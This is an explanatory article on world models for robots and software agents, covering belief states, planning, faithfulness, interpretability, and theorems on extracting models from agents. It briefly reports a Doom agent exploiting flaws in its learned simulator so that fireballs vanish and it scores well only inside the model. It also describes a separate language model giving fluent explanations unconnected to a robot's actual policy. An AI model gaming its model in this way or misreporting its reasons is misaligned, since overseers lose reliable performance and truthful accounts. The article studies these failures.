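# Interpretable and Queryable World Models for Robots and AI Agents

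## World models and what robots and software agents use them for

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, especially in response to the system's actions. A robot can use one to predict where an object will end up if pushed. A program that operates a web browser can use one to predict which page a click will open. Engineers once wrote these models by hand as equations or logical rules. Most new ones are neural networks, which learn from recordings of past observations and actions and store what they learn as millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

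### States, actions and predictions

Suppose a kitchen robot has to move a mug along a counter, past a glass. The glass is so close to the mug's path that the gripper won't fit through the gap, so the robot has to shove the mug and let it slide. The mug's lid hides whether it is empty or full.

The *state* is the set of facts about the environment that are enough to predict what happens next: where the mug and the glass are, how fast they are moving, how slippery the counter is, and how much the mug weighs. An *observation* is the data from the sensors, here a camera image, which doesn't show the mug's weight. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as a shove of a given strength. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the robot takes action a in state s.

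The mug's hidden weight affects how far a shove sends it. Suppose the full mug weighs twice as much as the empty one. The same shove gives it half the speed, and since sliding distance grows with the square of the speed, it travels a quarter as far. A soft shove that sends the empty mug 20 cm, to the right spot beyond the glass, sends the full one only 5 cm. A shove twice as hard sends the full mug 20 cm and the empty one 80 cm, over the edge of the counter. So if full and empty mugs are equally common, a robot that has seen only the image should predict two outcomes for the soft shove, 20 cm and 5 cm, each with probability one half. A network trained to make a single prediction by minimizing squared error will tend to predict the average, 12.5 cm, where neither mug stops.

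One way to handle hidden facts is to keep a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every state the environment might be in. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard update. The robot runs its old beliefs b through the transition function, then reweights the result by how well each candidate state explains the new observation o:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

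Suppose the robot gives the soft shove and sees the mug stop near 5 cm. If a full mug stops there 90% of the time and an empty one 2% of the time (perhaps because of a sticky patch), the probability that the mug is full rises from 50% to 0.45/0.46, or about 98%.

Neural networks usually encode the history of observations and actions in a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and learn to predict the next list from the current one and the action. Zhu points out that these numbers need not match facts about the environment one to one. Latent states can also be predictable without being useful. For example, if an encoder turns every history into the same list, the next list is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the mug.

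### Acting from a policy and acting from predictions

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. The most direct way to get one is to record people doing the task and train a network to reproduce what they did. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two vision-language-action models (VLAs), learn this way to map camera images and a text instruction to robot actions. They do not explicitly predict how an object, such as a mug, will move.

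Zhu lists three weaknesses of learning from demonstrations. The demonstrations have to cover the situations the robot will meet. Small errors carry the robot into situations they didn't cover, where it makes larger errors. And training rewards only agreement with the demonstrators, so it doesn't push the robot to do better than they did. In the mug example, the demonstrators also know something the images don't show. They filled the mug themselves, so they know how hard to shove it. A policy that copies them from images alone gets identical images followed sometimes by a soft shove and sometimes by a hard one. If it reproduces that mixture, it will shove some empty mugs too hard and knock them onto the floor.

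The alternative is to predict and search. The robot proposes many candidate sequences of actions. For each one the model produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states that it makes by applying itself to its own output again and again, and the robot scores where the rollout ends. In *model-predictive control* (MPC) the robot executes only the start of the best sequence, looks again, and plans afresh. With a planning horizon of H steps and a cost c for ending in a bad state, the robot solves

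$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[c(s_{t+H})\right], \qquad s_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k)$$

A hard first shove has an even chance of breaking the mug. A soft one either moves the mug all the way or leaves it at 5 cm with its weight now fairly certain, and a second shove about 1.7 times as hard covers the remaining 15 cm. Choosing a cautious first shove and then replanning can therefore reveal the mug's weight without anyone programming a separate weighing step.

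Search is slower because every decision takes many rollouts, and inaccurate predictions can produce bad plans. Some systems therefore train a policy on the model's rollouts by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) and then let the policy act alone. Learning to predict can also help a system that makes no predictions once it is trained. Fast-WAM, a robot model that Zhu cites, learned to generate video frames and actions together. It could then produce actions without generating the frames, and did about as well as systems that generate both.

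The same terms apply to software agents. For an agent that uses websites, the state includes the data on the site's servers, the observation is the visible page, and an action is a click or typed text. Looking ahead is useful because some clicks, such as those that place an order or delete a file, are hard to undo. Zhu names WebDreamer and WebWorld among the systems that use a model as a separate simulator of what a website will do next.

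### Four kinds of network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in one observation and one action at a time and uses them to update its hidden state, a list of numbers it keeps from step to step. From the hidden state, it predicts the next observation or gives probabilities for several possible ones.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters to every part of a grid of pixels. It typically takes in the last few video frames and the action, and it outputs either the next frame or a short list of numbers that summarizes the current frame for another network.

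A transformer takes in the recent history as one sequence of tokens (pieces of images, words, actions) and computes how much each token should draw on the others. It then produces probabilities for the next token and repeats this to build the next observation one token at a time.

A diffusion model takes in random noise, earlier frames and the action, and removes the noise step by step. It produces one possible next frame or a whole clip, and starting from different noise produces a different result.

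The families overlap. The part of a diffusion model that removes noise is usually a CNN or a transformer, and many systems feed the output of an image encoder into an RNN or a transformer.

Engineers call such networks *black boxes* because it is hard to tell what the numbers inside them mean, even though anyone can print them out. The model that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built for a video game in *World Models* has about 6.1 million adjustable numbers and compresses each frame of the game into 64 more. Training set the adjustable numbers to whatever values made the predictions come out right, without reserving any of the 64 for a particular feature, such as the position of a fireball. The online version of the paper has sliders that let readers change these numbers and watch the picture change, which gives hints about what each number does but doesn't define it.

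### Renderers, simulators and planners

In reinforcement learning, "world model" often means a learned transition function together with a predictor of rewards (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). Elsewhere, the term can now mean almost any general-purpose simulator. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from the company World Labs, classifies these systems by what they output.

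A renderer outputs images for people to look at. Text-to-video systems are renderers, and so is Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive between them. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that another program can compute with. A planner outputs actions, and World Labs puts vision-language-action models (VLAs) in this class.

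Suppose the kitchen robot had a planner, a simulator and a renderer. The planner would output a shove directly, though a planner that maps images to actions without predicting anything is just a policy. With the simulator, the robot could try out shoves and read off the mug's final position in centimeters, once somebody had added a search procedure and a way to score the results. The renderer would be harder to use, because many video models learn from footage with no record of actions and so average over whatever the people in it did. Such a model can show the mug sliding past the glass without indicating which shove would make it slide. Engineers can add an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action from two successive observations, but Zhu warns that the robot may be unable to carry out some of the predicted transitions. A renderer that accepts the robot's actions as input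 still outputs images, so another component has to judge from the pixels whether the mug cleared the glass.

World Labs argues that simulation matters most of the three, because both appearances and the consequences of actions follow from geometry and physics. The company has a product in this class, Marble, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It concedes that AI-generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that cut through each other, which produces nonsensical physics. Photographs of a lidded mug also don't show its weight, so a simulator that starts from photographs has to guess it.

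### From Craik's small-scale model to learned ones

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which it uses to try out alternatives before acting. He described reasoning as translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back into events. The model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, worked because the pulleys combined oscillations the way a tide does. Craik also noted that any model must break down somewhere, because it has properties that the real process lacks or lacks some that the process has. He added that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct things. A world model has this problem if its latent state is the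 same for a full mug and an empty one.

Shakey, a wheeled robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, stored its world model as a list of logical statements about rooms, doors and boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by the statements that had to be true beforehand and those that the action would add or delete. An engineer could read the whole model and check any plan line by line. But people had to choose every symbol in advance and write the programs that linked the symbols to camera images, and those programs worked only in rooms that Shakey's builders had prepared.

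Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of conventional computers had steered AI in particular directions, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. His own robots used layers of simple behaviors that linked sensors to motors, and they checked the world itself repeatedly, whereas Shakey consulted its list. A robot of that kind would push the mug, feel the resistance and adjust. This is good engineering as long as mistakes can be corrected, but the robot can't undo a hard shove to an empty mug. A theorem from more than thirty years later shows that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model, whether or not anyone designed one into it. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply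 to Brooks, questioned the focus on robots and proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which researchers could study complete agents at lower cost.

Brooks's complaint applies most strongly to hand-written symbols. By 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a controller with an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the design in 2018 with three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, z. An RNN took z, the action and its own hidden state h, and predicted a probability distribution for the next z. A controller then used a single linear formula to choose the action from z and h. In a car-racing game, where an average score of 900 counts as solving the game, a controller with just 867 parameters averaged 906 using both z and h, compared with 632 using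 z alone. The controller did no search, since the hidden state already carried information about what was likely to come next.

Their other experiment used a scenario from the game Doom in which the agent dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The RNN learned from 10,000 episodes of random play, and the controller then trained entirely on the RNN's rollouts before it was run in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the paper as the first to make this kind of training work at scale from pixels. The RNN's output was a mixture of several bell curves, so it could represent "the monster fires" and "the monster holds its fire" as separate outcomes, as a good model of the mug does with 5 cm and 20 cm. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness went into each rollout, and it strongly affected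 the results.

| Temperature during training | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with near-perfect scores inside the model had learned nothing useful. At temperature 0.10, this was because the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. In early experiments, the agent also found ways of moving that made half-formed fireballs vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells that episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Ha and Schmidhuber attributed it partly to the controller's access to h, which they compared to giving a player the internal memory of the game engine. Adding randomness made such tricks harder to find, but at 1.30 the simulated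 game became too difficult to learn well. Even at the best setting, scores varied widely, with an average of 1092 and a standard deviation of 556.

Ha and Schmidhuber noticed the vanishing fireballs by watching the agent play, as the model had no line of code they could inspect for the rule about when a fireball disappears. Researchers disagree about whether such networks can still support the reasoning that robots and software agents need. According to Mint, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to learning a world model, while Li calls such models "wordsmiths in the dark", with no grounded understanding of what they describe.

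A separate question is what would change if people could read or query the model. If the robot's model had a variable named *mass*, an engineer could see that it held the weight of an empty mug, correct it and run the shove again. If the model could only be queried, the engineer could still find out what a hard shove would do if the mug were empty, before the robot moved. Would either ability lead to better plans, or to proof that a plan is safe, and how much would it reduce predictive accuracy?

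## Interpretable, queryable and faithful: three properties told apart

Reading the robot's model or asking it questions is of little use if the model is wrong about how mugs slide.

A world model is *interpretable* if a person can match its internal variables and rules to things in the environment and check them. It is *queryable* if it can answer specified questions about the environment beyond the one prediction it was trained to make. It is *faithful* if its latent state keeps all the information in the real state and evolves as the real environment does under the same actions. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

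### Faithful

Faithfulness has the most exact definition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state it for environments without randomness, where action a takes state s to exactly one next state, f(s, a). Let r(s) be the latent state that the model's encoder produces when the real state is s, and let f̂ be the transition function that the network has learned. The model is faithful if

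$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a, \quad\text{and}\quad r \text{ is injective.}$$

The equation requires two procedures to produce the same list of numbers. In the first, the robot encodes the scene and the network predicts the result of the shove. In the second, the robot actually shoves the mug and encodes the new scene. *Injective* means that two different states never get the same latent state, so the encoder loses no information.

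Suppose the mug's state is its position x in centimeters and its weight m, where m = 1 when it is empty and m = 2 when it is full. A soft shove moves it 20/m² cm, which gives the 20 cm and 5 cm from before. Suppose also that the encoder outputs two latent numbers, z₁ = x + m and z₂ = x − m. A full mug at position 0 becomes (2, −2), and after a soft shove to 5 cm it becomes (7, 3). The network therefore has to turn (2, −2) into (7, 3), and for an empty mug starting at 0 it has to turn (1, −1) into (21, 19). Adding 80/(z₁ − z₂)² to both numbers does this for every weight. If the network handles the other shoves the same way, the model is faithful, even though neither latent number is a position or a weight.

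An encoder that outputs only the mug's weight also satisfies the equation, because a shove doesn't change the weight and the network can copy its input. But this encoder discards the mug's position. Another model can keep both position and weight and still violate the equation by predicting that every mug moves 20 cm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore test the equation and the loss of information separately.

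The lid hides the weight, so an encoder given only a single photo cannot be injective, but one also given the history can be once a first shove has revealed the weight.

This standard covers every state and action, so no finite set of tests can establish it in an environment with infinitely many states. It also requires the model to keep facts that nobody needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a weaker standard, which requires the latent state to preserve the answers to a declared set of queries, over a stated horizon and to a stated tolerance. A logo on a cup, for example, may be irrelevant to whether the cup will spill but essential for identifying a chemical. The weaker standard seems more sensible for a robot with one job, though somebody has to know in advance which questions will come up.

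### Interpretable, to whom and for what

Interpretability is harder to define. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that the word had no formal technical meaning and separated three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, as anyone can with 20/m². It is *decomposable* if each part has an intuitive meaning, as m does. *Algorithmic transparency* is about understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will converge to a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories. The definition above is closest to decomposability, but it also requires that somebody can check the meaning.

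A model's state can be interpretable even when the rules that update it are not. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) rate the two separately in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, because some driving models predict a readable 3D map of occupied space but use a black box to update it. With a mug model like this, an engineer could correct the mug's weight but couldn't see why the full mug stopped short.

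Designers can build interpretability in, for example by reserving one latent variable for the mug's weight and training it to match readings from a scale. Peper and colleagues argue for doing this. They distinguish it from using physics only to improve training, which can leave the latent variables meaningless. Designers can instead search a trained network for information about the mug's weight, often with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it to predict where the mug will stop.

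A built-in label needs checking too. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical example of training data in which every heavy container is red. A variable labeled "weight" could then track redness instead, and nobody would notice until the robot handled an empty red mug. One way to check is to paint an empty mug red and see whether the variable's value changes.

Researchers disagree about how much the labels matter. *Physical AI* argues that physically meaningful readouts matter more than a name for every latent coordinate, because a consistent change of coordinates doesn't affect the predictions. Peper and colleagues object that verification over unreadable latent states gives no guarantee about the physical world. The two-number mug model easily meets both demands, because half the sum of its numbers is exactly the mug's position. When the readout is a trained network, any guarantee about the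 mug depends on the readout's accuracy.

Whether a model is readable enough also depends on the reader. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes the people who need interpretable models by their knowledge, goals and tasks. The engineer debugging the robot needs to see the weight variable and change it. Someone cooking next to the robot has no use for 20/m² and would rather have a warning before a hard shove. A safety inspector wants a claim that covers every mug.

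Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability because test scores leave out something that matters when a model is used. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, those patients would have received less of it. A doctor who could read the rule might catch this problem, while a good score on past patients would not reveal it.

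### Six kinds of question

The asthma rule answered one question correctly but was dangerous when used to answer another. The table lists kinds of query roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Query | Mug example | What it takes to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next state | Where will the mug stop after a soft shove? | Running the model, many times if outcomes vary |
| Value of a named quantity | How heavy is the mug? | A variable that holds the weight, or a readout that computes it |
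| Result of an intervention | What would a hard shove do? What if the mug were empty? | Running the model, if it has an input or variable for the thing to change |
| Counterfactual about a past event | A hard shove sent the mug over the edge. Where would a soft one have sent it? | Inferring the hidden causes from what happened, then rerunning with those causes fixed |
| Reachability | Can the glass ever fall? | One run can show "yes"; "no" needs the model's structure or an exhaustive search |
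| A claim about all cases | Does every mug travel at most 20 cm after one soft shove? | One run can refute it; a proof needs the model's structure or an exhaustive search |

A user can sometimes infer a named quantity from a model that can only run simulations. For example, if a simulated mug slides 5 cm after a soft shove, the model is simulating a full mug. Other systems can be queried directly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an interface that returns an object's likely locations without the agent taking a step.

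The distinction between predicting and intervening comes from Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) describes its three levels as association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses P(y | x) for the probability of y after *seeing* x and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y after *making* x happen.

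The human demonstrators matched each shove to the mug's weight, so every mug stopped at 20 cm. A network trained on the recordings would predict 20 cm after a hard shove, which is right for the recordings. But if the robot picks a hard shove without knowing the weight, half the mugs travel 80 cm. The network accepts actions as input and runs without error, but its answer is still wrong. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) makes the related demand that an intervention query specify the intervention, the task and the standard of correctness.

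A model can correctly predict the odds for every action and still get counterfactuals wrong. Suppose a simulator, starting from the photo, correctly predicts that a hard shove sends the mug 20 cm or 80 cm and a soft one 5 cm or 20 cm, with even odds in each case. The robot shoves hard and the mug travels 80 cm, off the counter. The mug must have been empty, so a soft shove would have sent it 20 cm. But the odds would be the same if the mugs that go 80 cm under a hard shove went 5 cm under a soft one, or if the two distances were unrelated. Only a model that represents the mug's weight, or something equivalent, links the two distances correctly.

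In general, many causal models fit the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual answers, so *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the answer. Without extra assumptions, the bounds tend to be loose and can even run from 0 to 1. The paper assumes, among other things, that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely in the counterfactual. In the simulator that leaves out weight, 20 cm was possible under the hard shove but didn't happen, so this assumption would cap its counterfactual probability at one half, when the true probability is 1. The problem disappears if the model is fully deterministic, because the results of interventions then determine the counterfactuals, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*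 (2021) notes.

The readable rule is better for establishing claims about all cases. Since 20/m² shrinks as m grows, no mug with m between 1 and 2 can travel farther than 20 cm after one soft shove. This argument covers every weight in that range, while ten thousand simulated shoves would test at most ten thousand of them.

Access to a model's structure isn't always enough to query it efficiently, though. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to check whether fixing some of a classifier's yes-or-no inputs guarantees the same output for all values of the rest. With 40 inputs left open, there are about a trillion combinations of values. The check can be done efficiently for one class of decision diagrams, which includes decision trees. For multilayer neural networks it is coNP-complete, which means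 that no method is efficient on all such networks unless P = NP, even when every weight is known.

Which kind of model is easier to query also depends on the question. For single-layer linear classifiers, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that settles an output, but hard to count how many ways of filling in the inputs give a "yes". The reverse is true for decision diagrams. So a linear classifier whose inputs all have sensible names can be easy to read and still be impractical to query. These are worst-case results about classifiers, and a particular world model may be much easier to analyze.

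### Hard cases

If a user can run a video simulator but can't inspect how it works, the simulator is queryable but not interpretable. The user can answer any question that they can turn into an experiment, such as shoving a mug to find its weight, but running the simulator doesn't establish that it is faithful. *Physical AI* similarly says that a video generator's interface alone doesn't establish that its responses to interventions or its physical quantities are correct.

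Now suppose the model is a program of 400,000 lines with sensible variable names. An engineer can find the weight and correct it, but nobody can check the whole program, so it is interpretable enough for the engineer's purpose but not for the inspector's. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Another program might still be able to prove things about the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable", and formal analysis doesn't require a person to be able to read every line.

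An opaque latent state that predicts perfectly is a larger version of the two-number mug. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built small examples by passing the true state through a nonlinear but reversible scramble. A linear readout recovered the state poorly, but a more flexible one recovered it completely. A model like this can be faithful without being interpretable. Injectivity guarantees that a readout exists, but someone has to build it before the model can answer "how heavy is the mug?"

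The rule "a soft shove moves any mug 20 cm" is readable and easy to query, but it is wrong about full mugs. An engineer can at least see the mistake by reading the rule, which leaves out weight.

People are most likely to be fooled by a fluent explanation that has no connection to the computation that produced the action. Suppose the robot's policy shoves a mug softly because most demonstrators did, and a separate language model, asked why, replies that the mug might be empty and a hard shove could send it over the edge. That is a good reason, but it isn't why the robot shoved softly, and the policy may have no variable for weight at all. *Physical AI* treats a fluent explanation as insufficient and calls for testable abilities instead. An easy test in this case is to put a label reading "full" on the mug, then repeat the task and the question. If the explanation now recommends a firm push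 and the robot still shoves softly, the explanation can't be relied on to predict what the robot will do. The replies count as answers from the robot's world model only if they come from the same model that the robot uses to choose its actions.

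## The argument that a capable agent must contain a world model

Many robots, like the ones Brooks built, run on a policy alone. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a policy that succeeds at enough different tasks must encode predictions about its surroundings, and that someone could extract them by querying the policy enough times. They also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, often taken to show something similar, establishes only that a certain kind of ideal controller is deterministic. Being deterministic doesn't require a world model, since a controller that does the same thing in every state is also deterministic.

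### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. It must be *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, and *stationary*, meaning the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also see the full state. The kitchen doesn't meet most of these conditions, because a smashed mug can't go back on the counter, spilled oil makes the counter more slippery, and the lid hides the mug's weight. So suppose for now that the mug is unbreakable and has no lid, and that a soft shove lands it on a marked spot with a fixed probability P. After each shove, the robot can fetch the mug and try again.

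Richens and colleagues write goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. A sub-goal combines a set of acceptable states and actions with a time, which can be *now*, *next* or *eventually*. An example is "eventually, the mug is at the start and the robot gives it a soft shove". A goal can be a chain of sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such chains. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

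The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in the history and a goal and outputs an action. It must be competent in the following sense. For every goal of depth at most n,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds})$$

where δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. There are no conditions on how anyone built or trained the agent.

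Theorem 1 states that such an agent's choices fully determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and that for n > 1 the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or as it manages deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal an accurate model if it maintained that level of performance on deep enough goals.

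### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof offers the agent bets. Suppose the robot will give the mug 50 soft shoves and can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can tap the counter first and then have *at most* k shoves land on the spot, or raise its arm first and then have *more than* k land there. The robot can't influence where a shove lands, so only its first move matters, because that move commits it to one side of the bet.

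An experimenter now raises k one step at a time and watches for the switch. If P = 0.3, then with k = 14 there is a 45% chance of at most 14 hits and a 55% chance of more, so a perfect robot raises its arm. With k = 15 there is a 57% chance of at most 15 hits, so the robot taps the counter. The switch comes at the median number of hits, 15, and dividing that by 50 gives 0.3, the value of P.

An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.3, it can choose the less likely side of a bet as long as that side is at least 70% as likely as the other. Here that allows a switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32. More shoves give a finer estimate. Each shove takes two sub-goals (giving the shove, then getting the required result) and the opening move takes one more, so 50 shoves make a goal of depth 101.

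Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The experimenter needs to observe only the robot's choices, not its internal activations. The procedure is the inverse of planning, since it derives the model from the policy and the goals.

### Rare events and one-step goals

At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.075 when P = 0.5. When P = 0.01, the maximum error falls to about 0.015, but that is larger than P itself, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%.

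A robot can make the same bets whether or not it knows that a rare accident is possible, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. Suppose each shove has a 1% chance of tipping over the glass. The chance of no accident in 50 shoves is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a perfect robot bets on "at most k accidents" for every k from 0 upward. A robot that treated the accident as impossible would do the same. With bets of this kind, the two robots first bet differently at 69 shoves, when the chance of at least one accident passes 50%. For a one-in-a-million accident, it takes about 690,000 shoves. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence, and note that an agent with a limited horizon or some failures need not learn every low-probability transition. To guarantee an estimate of a 1% probability to within a tenth of its value, the bound requires goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep, which makes it hard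 to prove a plan safe with an extracted model.

Agents that only look one step ahead don't have to learn a model. Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal at goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. In an environment where every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities. The same choices are therefore compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1, so no procedure can use them to narrow P down. Deeper goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare P with a number, such as 15 out of 50, and not only with the prospects of another action.

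### Extracting a model from a trained agent

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each training length, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. They then recovered the transition probabilities using a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error for some of these settings.

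| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the competence premise for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents are more likely to be good on average than good at everything.

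But the agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit transition function from its training data and planned with it. The experimenters recovered a transition function from each agent's choices without looking at the original. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it doesn't test the more interesting claim that an agent built without a model will acquire one. The errors also level off beyond depth 50, presumably because the bets had by then revealed nearly everything the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

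### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

Two of the theorem's assumptions can fail in practice, because real policies often choose at random among several actions and real robots rarely see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the agent randomizes, the argument requires δ below one half, because a robot that knows nothing about mugs can choose its side of each bet by tossing a coin. It will then win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible policy. With δ below one half, the agent must favor the likelier side when the odds are lopsided enough, so its preferences again reveal P, though less precisely. For depth 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error bound rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12.

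The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so even a blindfolded robot would have to encode the kitchen's transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true state, which the robot never sees, and have no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually push the mug from the right place 50 times. It can achieve the goal without noticing, so only the opening bet requires knowledge. If the goals referred to observations instead, the result would fail, because a fully blindfolded robot could be optimal without encoding anything about the kitchen. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result. The extension is correct, but it gives little reason to think that a robot that copes well with lidded mugs must have modeled their weight.

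Cifuentes also simplified the bets. The original 50-shove goal, written in temporal logic, lists every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ chains. Bets between one run of successes and one run of failures, like those in the experiment above, need only two chains. He proved that, for deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error of an estimate from such bets shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

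### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning store a *Q-value* for each state, action and goal, which is the total reward they can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* when these Q-values determine the transition function.

An agent's Q-values can contain information about its environment that can't be recovered from its choices. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the mug is on the spot right after the shove, and later rewards count for nothing. The Q-value of a soft shove is then the probability that the mug lands there. An observer can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of the one-step agents in Theorem 2, but could learn all of them from the agents' Q-values.

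With a single goal and a longer horizon, different transition functions can produce identical Q-values, which researchers call *value equivalence*. In a maze with one exit, the value of a square depends on its distance from the exit. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the Q-values don't show which of them a move leads to. Adding a second exit as another goal would usually give the two squares different values for that goal, because they are unlikely to be equally far from the second exit too.

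For a finite environment the argument is a set of linear equations. Let M(g, s′) be the reward under goal g for arriving in state s′ plus the discounted value of carrying on from there. The Q-value is the average of M over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} M(g,s')\,P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad MP = Q$$

Each goal gives one equation, and each possible next state has one unknown probability. Suppose a shove leaves the mug on the left, in the middle or on the right. Under one goal, these positions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the Q-value is 0.65. The probability that the mug ends up on the left must therefore be 0.3, but the other 0.7 could be split in any way between the middle and the right. Under another goal, the positions are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the Q-value is 0.6. The probability that it ends up on the right must therefore be 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the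 middle.

In general, the equations have a unique solution when M has full rank, which requires at least as many goals as states. If an action has at most N possible results and these are known, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all reward functions, as in the example. If actions have no randomness, one goal is typically enough, because only one next state has to be found, the one that matches the Q-value. Random actions can require more than one goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upward, there are environments where the Q-values for a single goal don't determine P, even when every policy and discount rate can be compared.

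Their extraction method, *P-learning*, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it fits them, with no new data from the environment. This reverses ordinary Q-learning, which adjusts Q-values until they fit the environment. When the goals do not determine a unique transition function, the result depends on the initial guess.

In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly when moves had no randomness. A windy version, in which each move has only a few possible results, took 4 goals, and a version with teleporting took 20. Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has a continuous state space, where the theory requires infinitely many goals of the type used. The experimenters trained agents on four, all fingertip positions. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted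 model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at goals the agents had never practiced, including reaching a given joint velocity.

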